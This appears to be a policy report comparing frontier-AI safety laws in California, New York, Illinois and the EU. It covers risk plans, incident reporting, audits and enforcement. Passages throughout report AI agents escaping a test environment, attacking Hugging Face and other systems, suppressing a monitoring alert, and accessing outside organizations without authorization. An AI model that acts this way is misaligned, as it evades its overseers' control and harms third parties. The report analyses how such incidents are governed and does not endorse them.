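OpenAI was using these agents inside the company, so the exclusion for tests would probably not apply. The monitoring was OpenAI's own, so suppressing an alert hides something from the developer, which is arguably deceptive. OpenAI could answer that an agent can switch off monitoring without trying to mislead anyone, or that the episode did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A cautious company would have reported it anyway. OpenAI may have done so, but outsiders cannot check because the reports are confidential.

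OpenAI itself appears to think SB 53 covers too little. In August it asked California to extend the law to serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Legislators had narrowed the definition deliberately. A California Legislature analysis of the final amendments lists a change limiting some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". This follows the California Report's advice to start narrowly. But it also means the state may receive no report when a developer loses control of a model and nobody is hurt, even though such near misses are often the best warning of a worse accident.

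### The published cases and the unpublished ones

By November 16, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, according to a count by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that Xinhua reported. Each would need separate analysis under SB 53. Unless an incident led to death, injury or catastrophic damage, OpenAI had to report it only if the agent had deceived the company in the way the law describes.

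Publishing the cases was therefore probably mostly voluntary, and the public account may be far from complete. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the company had publicly disclosed at most a third of these incidents.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how serious the undisclosed incidents were, because the company has not described them. They could be trivial. An agent that briefly reaches a website it was supposed to avoid might count as a loss of control, and OpenAI might reasonably have published the serious cases first. SB 53 does not require a developer to report losing control of its models if nobody died or was injured, even if it happens 80 times.

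KQED reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. The other companies may have had none or may not have disclosed them. California requires companies to reveal when hackers have breached their data, but it has no equivalent requirement for developers to tell the public when their models carry out a hack.

### California's lawsuit

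Bonta was already in a position to scrutinize OpenAI. In 2025 he approved its corporate restructuring under a binding agreement that required, among other things, an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He announced an investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena on September 30. By then, Pennsylvania's attorney general had joined other states in demanding information about the July attack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

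On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute. It does not list SB 53, and neither Boone nor Xinhua reports a claim under that law.

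SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and California courts let plaintiffs use it to pursue violations of other statutes. Bonta's allegations that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow "its own internal policies" also resemble two things that SB 53 forbids. If those policies include the company's published risk plan, the second allegation would describe a violation of SB 53.

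The older laws give the state some advantages. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta can challenge a misleading assurance about any kind of security, not only one about catastrophic risk or the company's risk plan. He also does not have to prove that the Hugging Face attack was a critical safety incident.

OpenAI promised that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading because the company deliberately removed protections during experiments and kept testing despite evidence that its defenses were too weak. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

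No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models escaped the test environment, compromised some of the company's research systems and attacked Hugging Face, and that it had turned off safety filters for the test. The outcome of the lawsuit depends on what OpenAI knew beforehand, whether its public assurances were misleading, and whether better precautions would have prevented the attack, all of which remain in dispute.

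Bonta lists "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information" among the agents' targets, presumably referring to Australia. He does not allege in that passage that the agents took patients' records, and OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that they had.

The public-nuisance claim may be harder to win. It concerns interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people, whereas the known victims are particular organizations. Bonta argues that the danger extends to anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer. A court would have to decide whether that risk is enough, even though most of it has not yet led to harm.

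The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Bonta alleges that the company obstructed his investigation by withholding details of "the full universe of incidents". CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that he says it answered his subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

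OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He also objected that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

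That objection has some force, because much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from OpenAI, and a competitor that had said nothing about similar failures would be harder to sue. If companies conclude from the lawsuit that disclosing incidents makes them easier to sue, they may publish less. But if Bonta's count is right, OpenAI left most of its incidents out of its public account, and the state learned how many there were only by investigating.

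## New York and Illinois: a state regulator and a yearly audit

Laws in New York and Illinois give those states more regular ways to check on developers than an investigation like California's. Both copy most of SB 53, including the ten subjects of a risk plan and the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. New York adds an office that can write rules, and Illinois adds a yearly independent audit.

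### The RAISE Act as first signed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators that they would later amend it. The version she signed was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a developer to have a written "safety and security protocol" before it deployed a frontier model. The protocol had to describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also had to cover security against sophisticated attackers, explain in detail how the developer tested its models, and name the senior staff responsible for compliance.

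Developers also had to install appropriate safeguards and could not deploy a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and testing, so the ban would have applied to some models that no customer had used.

Under the ban, a company could not have excused a dangerous release by saying it had followed its own plan. Suppose a plan allowed the release of any model that helped fewer than half of untrained volunteers make a nerve agent, and the company released one that helped 40% of them. The company would have followed its plan, which is most of what SB 53 requires, but New York could still have sued it for taking an unreasonable risk.

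Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The ban was vague because the act did not define "unreasonable". Legislators could have defined the term but removed the ban instead.

### What the March 2026 amendments replaced

The amendments that Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, repealed the body of the act and put a new text in its place.

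| | Signed in December 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Safety and security protocol | Risk plan on California's ten subjects |
| Dangerous models | No deployment at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Safeguards | Developers must install appropriate ones | Developers must describe theirs and follow their own plans |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty |
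| Companies with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Regulator | No new office | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) had put the ban first among the differences between New York's bill and California's. After the amendments, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* described the two states' required risk plans and transparency reports as identical.

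California and New York list the same subjects but word the requirement slightly differently. California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. OpenAI's statement that it "may" seek input from outside experts arguably describes an approach, but it is hard to call it a detailed account of how the company handles outside assessment. New York's attorney general therefore has a somewhat better argument against a vague plan than California's does.

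The amendments also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. The New York State Senate had originally included theft of a model's weights, the critical failure of a technical control, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. These events counted if they provided clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt or they happened during a test.

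OpenAI's models would very probably have met that definition when they escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The amended act uses California's definition, so New York would face the same uncertainty over whether the models had deceived their developer.

The original act also let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to stop violating it. The amended version allows only penalties, so New York would probably have to seek such an order under other laws, as Bonta has done in California.

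### New York's office for AI developers

The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office under the superintendent of financial services will carry it out. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay their share of its costs before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and a publicly traded one must list only owners of at least 50%. A company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or the model gets a new owner.

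The office must publish a list of the companies that have submitted this filing, so the public will know which developers consider themselves covered, a question SB 53 leaves open. The filing contains nothing about safety.

The office divides its expenses among large developers in "pro rata shares", a term the New York State Senate did not define. If the office cost $6 million a year and eight companies paid equally, each would owe $750,000. If the shares were based on revenue, the largest companies would pay most of the cost.

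A company that does not file, or does not correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day in addition to what it owes. The office can impose this after a hearing, without going to court. A full year's delay would cost only $365,000, but the attorney general could seek other penalties.

The power to make rules is the most important addition. The office may adopt regulations to implement the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The statute's examples include disclosing what happened after an incident and sending risk plans directly to the office.

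The office could therefore fill several gaps left by California's system. For example, it could probably require companies to announce when they finish their yearly review or to present their thresholds in a common format. Its power to set a company's thresholds or forbid a release is much less clear, because the amended act contains no safety standard for such a rule to implement.

Developers must also get the office's agreement to send internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months, whereas California requires only written notice. The New York office may share the summaries and incident reports with other government bodies, but both are exempt from public-records requests.

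In New York, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. It therefore cannot wait for its investigation to end. Fernhill AI, the invented company whose engineers discovered a break-in at a chemical plant at 2 p.m. on August 10, would have to report by 2 p.m. on August 13, 12 days before its deadline in California.

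Like California's, New York's deadline would not have shortened the nearly eight weeks OpenAI took to document the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal.

From 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report with anonymized information about incidents. The office can use the report to recommend any change to the act, including a broader definition of an incident, which is outside the scope of the California Department of Technology's yearly recommendations.

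The attorney general can seek penalties for the same kinds of violation as in California, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. Unlike California's law, the act has no section protecting employees who report danger. An early version from the New York State Senate had one that also covered contractors and unpaid advisers.

### Illinois's additions to the California model

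Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers.

The act mostly resembles the other two. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York, but must tell both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Large developers file a disclosure statement with that agency, renew it every year instead of every two, and pay a share of the agency's costs.

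Davis Wright Tremaine also lists stronger internal whistleblower duties among Illinois's distinctive features, but SB 53 already requires the same anonymous reporting channel and regular updates.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to make the summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable. Researchers could then use a program to collect every company's summaries and see, for instance, which companies had used outside evaluators.

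Disclosure statements, transparency reports, incident reports and internal-use summaries start on January 1, 2027, and risk plans and audits start on January 1, 2028. A transparency report published in 2027 must therefore summarize risk assessments made under a plan that Illinois does not yet require. This should cause little trouble, because California already requires the same companies to have a plan.

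Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The Illinois General Assembly listed failure to have an audit as a violation and copied New York's penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement.

### How the Illinois audit works

Each large developer must hire an auditor every year, beginning on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may appear well into 2028 or later.

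The developer chooses the auditor. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company may restrict copying and note-taking, impose confidentiality, and require the auditor to read the materials on company premises. The act does not make clear whether the right to "materials" lets an auditor test a model or interview employees.

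The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which contains the Illinois version of SB 53's rules on risk plans, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have enough power to do their jobs.

The yearly audit will show for the first time whether a company did its yearly review, because an auditor who finds that the company skipped it would have good reason to report a material deviation from the law.

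Incident reporting comes under Section 15, which the audit does not cover. A company could fail to report a serious incident and still receive a clean audit, unless it had also broken a promise in its risk plan.

The auditor also does not have to decide whether the risk plan is adequate. If a plan requires three executives to discuss the test results before each release, the auditor can check the minutes to see whether they did, but the audit does not cover whether they should have released the model.

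The auditor then writes and signs a report on whether the company has "substantially complied". The report must describe and explain any material deviations, recommend better procedures for compliance, assess the internal controls and set out the audit's methods. It must also name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency agency. It must keep the complete report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years.

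The state may never see the complete report. The two offices can request access, but the company can still redact what the act allows it to withhold from the public, such as trade secrets. But the legislature seems to have expected the state to obtain some complete reports, because it exempted them from public-records requests. An earlier draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), was clearer because it would have let companies keep from the state only what federal law required them to withhold.

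The act gives auditors no express power to object to redactions or to tell readers that important evidence is missing. METR had more freedom when it reviewed Anthropic's research, because it could disclose that the company's removal of material had affected the review's conclusions.

### From SB 1047 to Illinois

Legislators in California and New York had proposed similar audits before Illinois adopted one.

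| Proposal | Planned start | What the auditor would check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | January 1, 2026 | Compliance with the bill's safety duties | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| Early RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | When the act took effect | Compliance with the act's safety duties | Gone from the version Hochul signed |
| SB 53, California, July 2025 | 2030 | Compliance with the developer's own safety protocol | Legislators removed it by September 2025 |
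| SB 315, Illinois, draft of May 11, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Compliance with the section on risk plans and reports | Legislators delayed it by a year and revised it |

SB 1047's audits would have begun in 2028 under amendments listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, but the later text in the California Legislature's *SB 1047* moved the start to 2026.

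That bill, like the early RAISE Act, would have given auditors a harder job than Illinois does. It would have banned the use or release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required the auditor to check compliance with the ban. To do that, the auditor would almost certainly have had to consider whether the safeguards were good enough.

Illinois took much of its wording from the early RAISE Act, including the phrase "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this section". But the Illinois section contains no ban on unreasonable risk and no duty to install appropriate safeguards, so the auditor has much less to check under almost the same clause. If Illinois later added a minimum safety standard to that section, the existing audit clause would require auditors to check compliance with it.

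In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added yearly audits to SB 53 despite objections from the technology industry. According to the committee, legislators later dropped the audits because of concerns from opponents including two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress.

In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech had included audits in another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, before he became the chief House sponsor of SB 315. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the text with the audit clause on May 11, 2026. The Senate passed an amended version 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

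The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Their support probably made it easier to pass, as did revisions to the audit clause between May 11 and the Senate vote. In those revisions, legislators gave companies another year to prepare and let them restrict how auditors handle secret material. They also replaced a duty to list "any identified instances of noncompliance" with one to describe material deviations.

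Other revisions made the audit stricter. The May 11 draft had no rules on competence or conflicts of interest and no deadline for publication. It required only that audits be "consistent with best practices".

### The dispute over audits

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection chose 2030 as the starting date for SB 53's audits because it considered AI auditing a "nascent industry" that needed time to grow. Illinois's audits start two years earlier, in 2028. Anthropic has described outside review as an experiment, which supports the committee's concern.

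But Illinois will not need many auditors. Zhu's study of public risk plans covered only twelve developers, and some of those may not meet the state's thresholds. Much of the work is also ordinary auditing, such as checking that a test took place before a release or that the right person approved a decision. Audit firms need AI specialists for harder questions, such as whether a developer tested a model as thoroughly as it promised in its plan. A legal deadline gives the firms a reason to hire and train those specialists, which they might otherwise put off.

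The lack of established procedures is a more serious problem, because two careful auditors could disagree about what counts as substantial compliance, and readers might mistake that disagreement for a difference between the companies. California has considered supervising auditors directly. A bill described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* would, starting in 2027, require anyone conducting a state-mandated AI audit to enroll with a state agency, pay a fee and provide details of their methods.

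The cost of an audit is a weak objection for companies of this size. A $3 million audit would take 0.6% of yearly revenue at a company just above the threshold and 0.03% at one with $10 billion. But at that price, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be only a third of the audit's cost, so a company that cared only about money would skip its first audit. Losing safety researchers' time may be a greater burden than the fee, since they would have to answer the auditor's questions instead of doing other work.

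Conflicts of interest are harder to dismiss. The developer picks and pays its auditor and can replace it the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Illinois forbids the most obvious conflicts, such as an auditor owning shares in the client or taking a bonus for a favorable report. It does not require developers to change auditors periodically or get the state's approval for their choice. It is also unclear whether a large consulting contract would count as a "financial interest".

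Publication provides some protection against lenient audits, because an auditor that approves a careless company risks its reputation. That risk is small, however, if heavy redactions or the company's secrecy keep outsiders from later learning what the auditor missed.

The most serious objection is that an audit may make a weak plan look credible. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said that under SB 53 developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and then have to follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). A compliance audit checks only whether a company did what it promised, so a reader who sees that the company passed may wrongly conclude that its models are safe.

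Audits could also give companies more reason to make vague promises, because a company with precise rules risks a public list of its deviations, which the attorney general could use as evidence.

Still, it matters whether companies keep their promises. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois act as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Verification would help even if the plans did not change. The auditor's assessment of internal controls may also reveal that a company has given nobody the authority to enforce a good plan.

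An audit could help settle questions such as whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor could have examined the internal evidence behind OpenAI's decision and published a conclusion about whether the company had broken its own rules. But with yearly audits, that conclusion might have come many months after the release. Evaluators embedded in the company, an idea under discussion in California, could raise such a problem while there was still time to add the safeguards.

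## The European Union's Code of Practice

In the European Union, developers give a regulator the details that they keep from the public. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, places extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 55, they must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says these duties began on August 2, 2025. Its AI Office enforces them.

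The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do any of this. The Commission therefore asked independent experts to draft a code of practice, which it released on July 10, 2025. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) concerns systemic risk, and it sets out ten commitments for companies that sign.

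### A voluntary way to meet a legal duty

Signing is voluntary because the code is only one way of complying with the Act. A company that does not sign has the same duties under Article 55 but must find another way to show the AI Office that it meets them. It should expect more questions, since the office knows less about its methods.

The code says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so the AI Office could still find that a company that followed the code had broken the law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes compliance with the code as creating a presumption that a company meets the Act's requirements, but under the Act, a presumption of conformity comes from following formal European standards.

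In the first year, the main benefit of signing the code was leniency. The European Commission promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every commitment immediately. This leniency ended on August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

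### Systemic risk and the 10^25 threshold

The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and customers that use the model.

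The European definition of systemic risk is much broader than the definition of catastrophic risk in the American state laws, because it sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. A model that manipulated millions of voters without injuring anyone could pose a systemic risk in Europe, but probably not a catastrophic risk under California's definition.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. A company can argue that its model is less capable than presumed, and the Commission can designate a model that used less computing power. There is no revenue threshold, though small and medium-sized companies may send less detailed reports.

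Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI dropped mass manipulation from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but by signing the code it agreed to keep assessing that risk for the AI Office. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to privacy or democratic processes.

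### Who signed

The European Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and many smaller companies, but no Chinese developers. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. By the summer of 2026, most relevant providers had signed, according to the Commission.

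xAI's partial signature still covers the documents that matter most here. It committed xAI to explain every update of its framework in a changelog, so the AI Office may have the reasons for the June 2026 revision that Zhu could not find in public.

### What the framework must contain

Each signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework, the European equivalent of a risk plan. It gives a high-level description of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, and must include:

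- the points during a model's development and use at which the company will run quick extra tests;
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and the reasons for choosing them;
- the safeguards the company would need at each level of risk;
- estimates of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far;
- whether and how governments and other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead;
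- who is responsible for managing the risks;
- how it will update the framework.

For each of the four risks that every signatory must assess, a company must define measurable levels based on what a model can do. At least one level must be higher than the model has reached. The company must also allow a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. For example, a company might set a level at 40% of the steps in making a pathogen and find that its new model completes 36%. If past tests have understated models' abilities by up to ten percentage points, the company should treat the model as having reached that level.

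Signatories promise to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If they don't, they must take steps such as withholding or recalling the model, and they must also add safeguards and assess it again. SB 53 has no such rule. But the European promise also depends on the company's judgment, since the company chooses the risk levels and decides what is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge a lenient choice more easily than a reader in California can, because the company must justify it in writing.

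The code is more specific about security. A company must name the kinds of attacker its defenses are meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. However, a model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can download.

### The assessment due every 12 months

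A signatory must assess its framework within 12 months of placing a model on the market, and every 12 months after that. It must do so earlier if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate, that it isn't following the framework, or that either is about to happen. Samwald and colleagues give three examples of such grounds:

- The company is about to change how it develops models in a way that could make their risks unacceptable.
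- A serious incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks are already unacceptable.
- The risks have changed materially, for instance because users have found a way around a safeguard or a model has gained new abilities.

The incident can involve a similar model from another company, so after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other signatories with comparable models had reason to ask whether their own frameworks were still adequate. Near misses also count, which makes the European trigger more sensitive than California's definition of a critical safety incident.

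The assessment has two parts. First, the company judges whether its procedures suit its current models and those it expects to develop or use over the next 12 months. Second, it lists every case since the last assessment in which it did not follow its framework, and explains why. If it might depart from the framework again, it must write a plan to prevent that. It must then make any needed updates to the framework without undue delay, and record what it changed, how and why, with a version number and date.

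The European assessment is far more demanding than California's, because California requires a review but no written findings. Its main weakness is that the code sets no deadline for sending the assessment to the AI Office. A company must send the updated framework, but could keep the list of its own lapses until the office asked for it.

### The report on each model

Before releasing a model, a signatory must write a Safety and Security Model Report. It describes how the company developed the model, how people are expected to use it, and how it is supposed to behave. The company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. For example, a company that argued its model was safe because no user could remove its filters would have to write a new report if someone found a way to remove them.

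The company's report to the AI Office must also include all test results relevant to the systemic risks, along with the tasks, scoring methods and comparisons with human performance where those apply. For each relevant test, the company must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These help the office check whether the company has interpreted a score correctly, and the office can ask for more.

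Companies must also include any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers. A company that used no outside evaluator must explain why it qualified for an exception. Companies must also outline how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems, which gives the office some information about models that have not yet been built.

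The company must update the report whenever something materially undermines its case for accepting the risks. With a few exceptions, it must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

### Deadlines

| Document | When the company must finish it | When the AI Office must receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release | Within five business days of the company's final approval |
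| Updated framework | Without undue delay after an assessment | Within five business days of final approval |
| Model report | Before release | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| Updated model report | Within a reasonable time, but before release if the company has deliberately changed the model | Within five business days of final approval |
| First report on a serious incident | No separate deadline | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement |
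| Later incident reports | No separate deadline | At least every four weeks, with a final report within 60 days after the company resolves the incident |

A company may use the 15-day extension only if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The company must immediately send an interim report that justifies the risks and describes any important changes to the wider risk landscape.

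Suppose Fernhill AI, the invented developer with a new model due on March 9, 2027, also signs the code and notifies the Commission on February 1. It must approve its framework by February 23 and send it to the AI Office by March 2. Its model report is due on the day of release. The AI Office would have a week to read the framework before release, but no guaranteed time to read the report.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These deadlines apply even if the company only has good reason to suspect that its model was involved. If Fernhill's model broke into a chemical plant's control system on August 10, the company would probably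 have until August 15 to report a cybersecurity breach. Unlike in California, it wouldn't matter whether the model had deceived Fernhill. Poor monitoring would delay the report in both places.

### What reaches the public

Signatories must publish summaries of their framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the company makes the first judgment. It could argue that the AI Office already has everything needed to assess the risk. Outsiders could reply that publication is necessary because independent researchers can find mistakes the office missed.

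A published summary of a model report must include high-level descriptions of the safeguards and the risk assessment's results. The company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that meets the code's criteria for being at least as safe as one already assessed. If all its models qualify, it doesn't have to publish its framework either.

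The code sets no deadline for these summaries. Unlike SB 53, it also doesn't require companies to describe what they removed. Readers of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, cannot tell how much longer or more precise the full European document is.

### Reporting to a regulator or to everyone

A confidential report can contain information that would be dangerous or self-defeating to publish. A detailed list of security measures would help a thief, and other developers could train their models on published test questions, which would make the test results meaningless. A company may also be franker about its doubts if competitors and potential plaintiffs won't read the report. The code encourages frankness by stating that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

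Unlike most readers of a report, the AI Office can also compare several companies' unpublished results, demand missing evidence and ask for access to the model. It has the power to act if it finds the risk unacceptable.

But this arrangement depends on one office having enough skilled staff and being willing to confront powerful companies. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the enforcing unit had 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If an overworked official accepts a weak argument in a confidential report, nobody outside can point out the error.

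Public documents have many more readers. The Midas Project and Zhu could both check companies' promises by comparing published texts, without a regulator's permission. Publication also lets customers and employees judge a company for themselves. But companies know who will be reading, and can protect themselves by writing vaguely.

The European system collects better evidence than California's, but that evidence gets less scrutiny. The AI Office could partly close this gap by comparing each public summary with the full text to see whether the summary is misleading, but the code doesn't require it to. The ODI, a British institute that promotes open data, warned in a review of the code that poorly designed transparency could give people "a false sense of security". It also joined other groups in criticizing the final round of drafting, which focused on the companies that provide the models.

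### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office received its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on schedule on August 2, 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, had postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

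The office can now demand information, test models, require safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The percentage sets the limit for companies with more than €500 million in turnover, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The European Commission nonetheless calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and plans to use its powers when those are not enough.

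The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In September, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for companies to get their advanced models under control, and mentioned recalls as an option in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

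OpenAI and Anthropic became the first real test cases. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent both companies requests about their agents after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The requests concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked for more information, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

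Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers doubt the Act covers these incidents. Its rules concern models on the EU market, while OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. The Commission can answer that companies must manage systemic risk throughout a model's life. The code supports this view, since signatories accept that their duties cover development before release, but it cannot extend the law. If the Act does not cover a model during testing, a company that broke its promises about that model might face no fine.

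The duty to report incidents is also unsettled. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act required it to do so, but that future incidents may fall outside the requirement. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. Both accounts could be true if the AI Office did not pass on what OpenAI told it.

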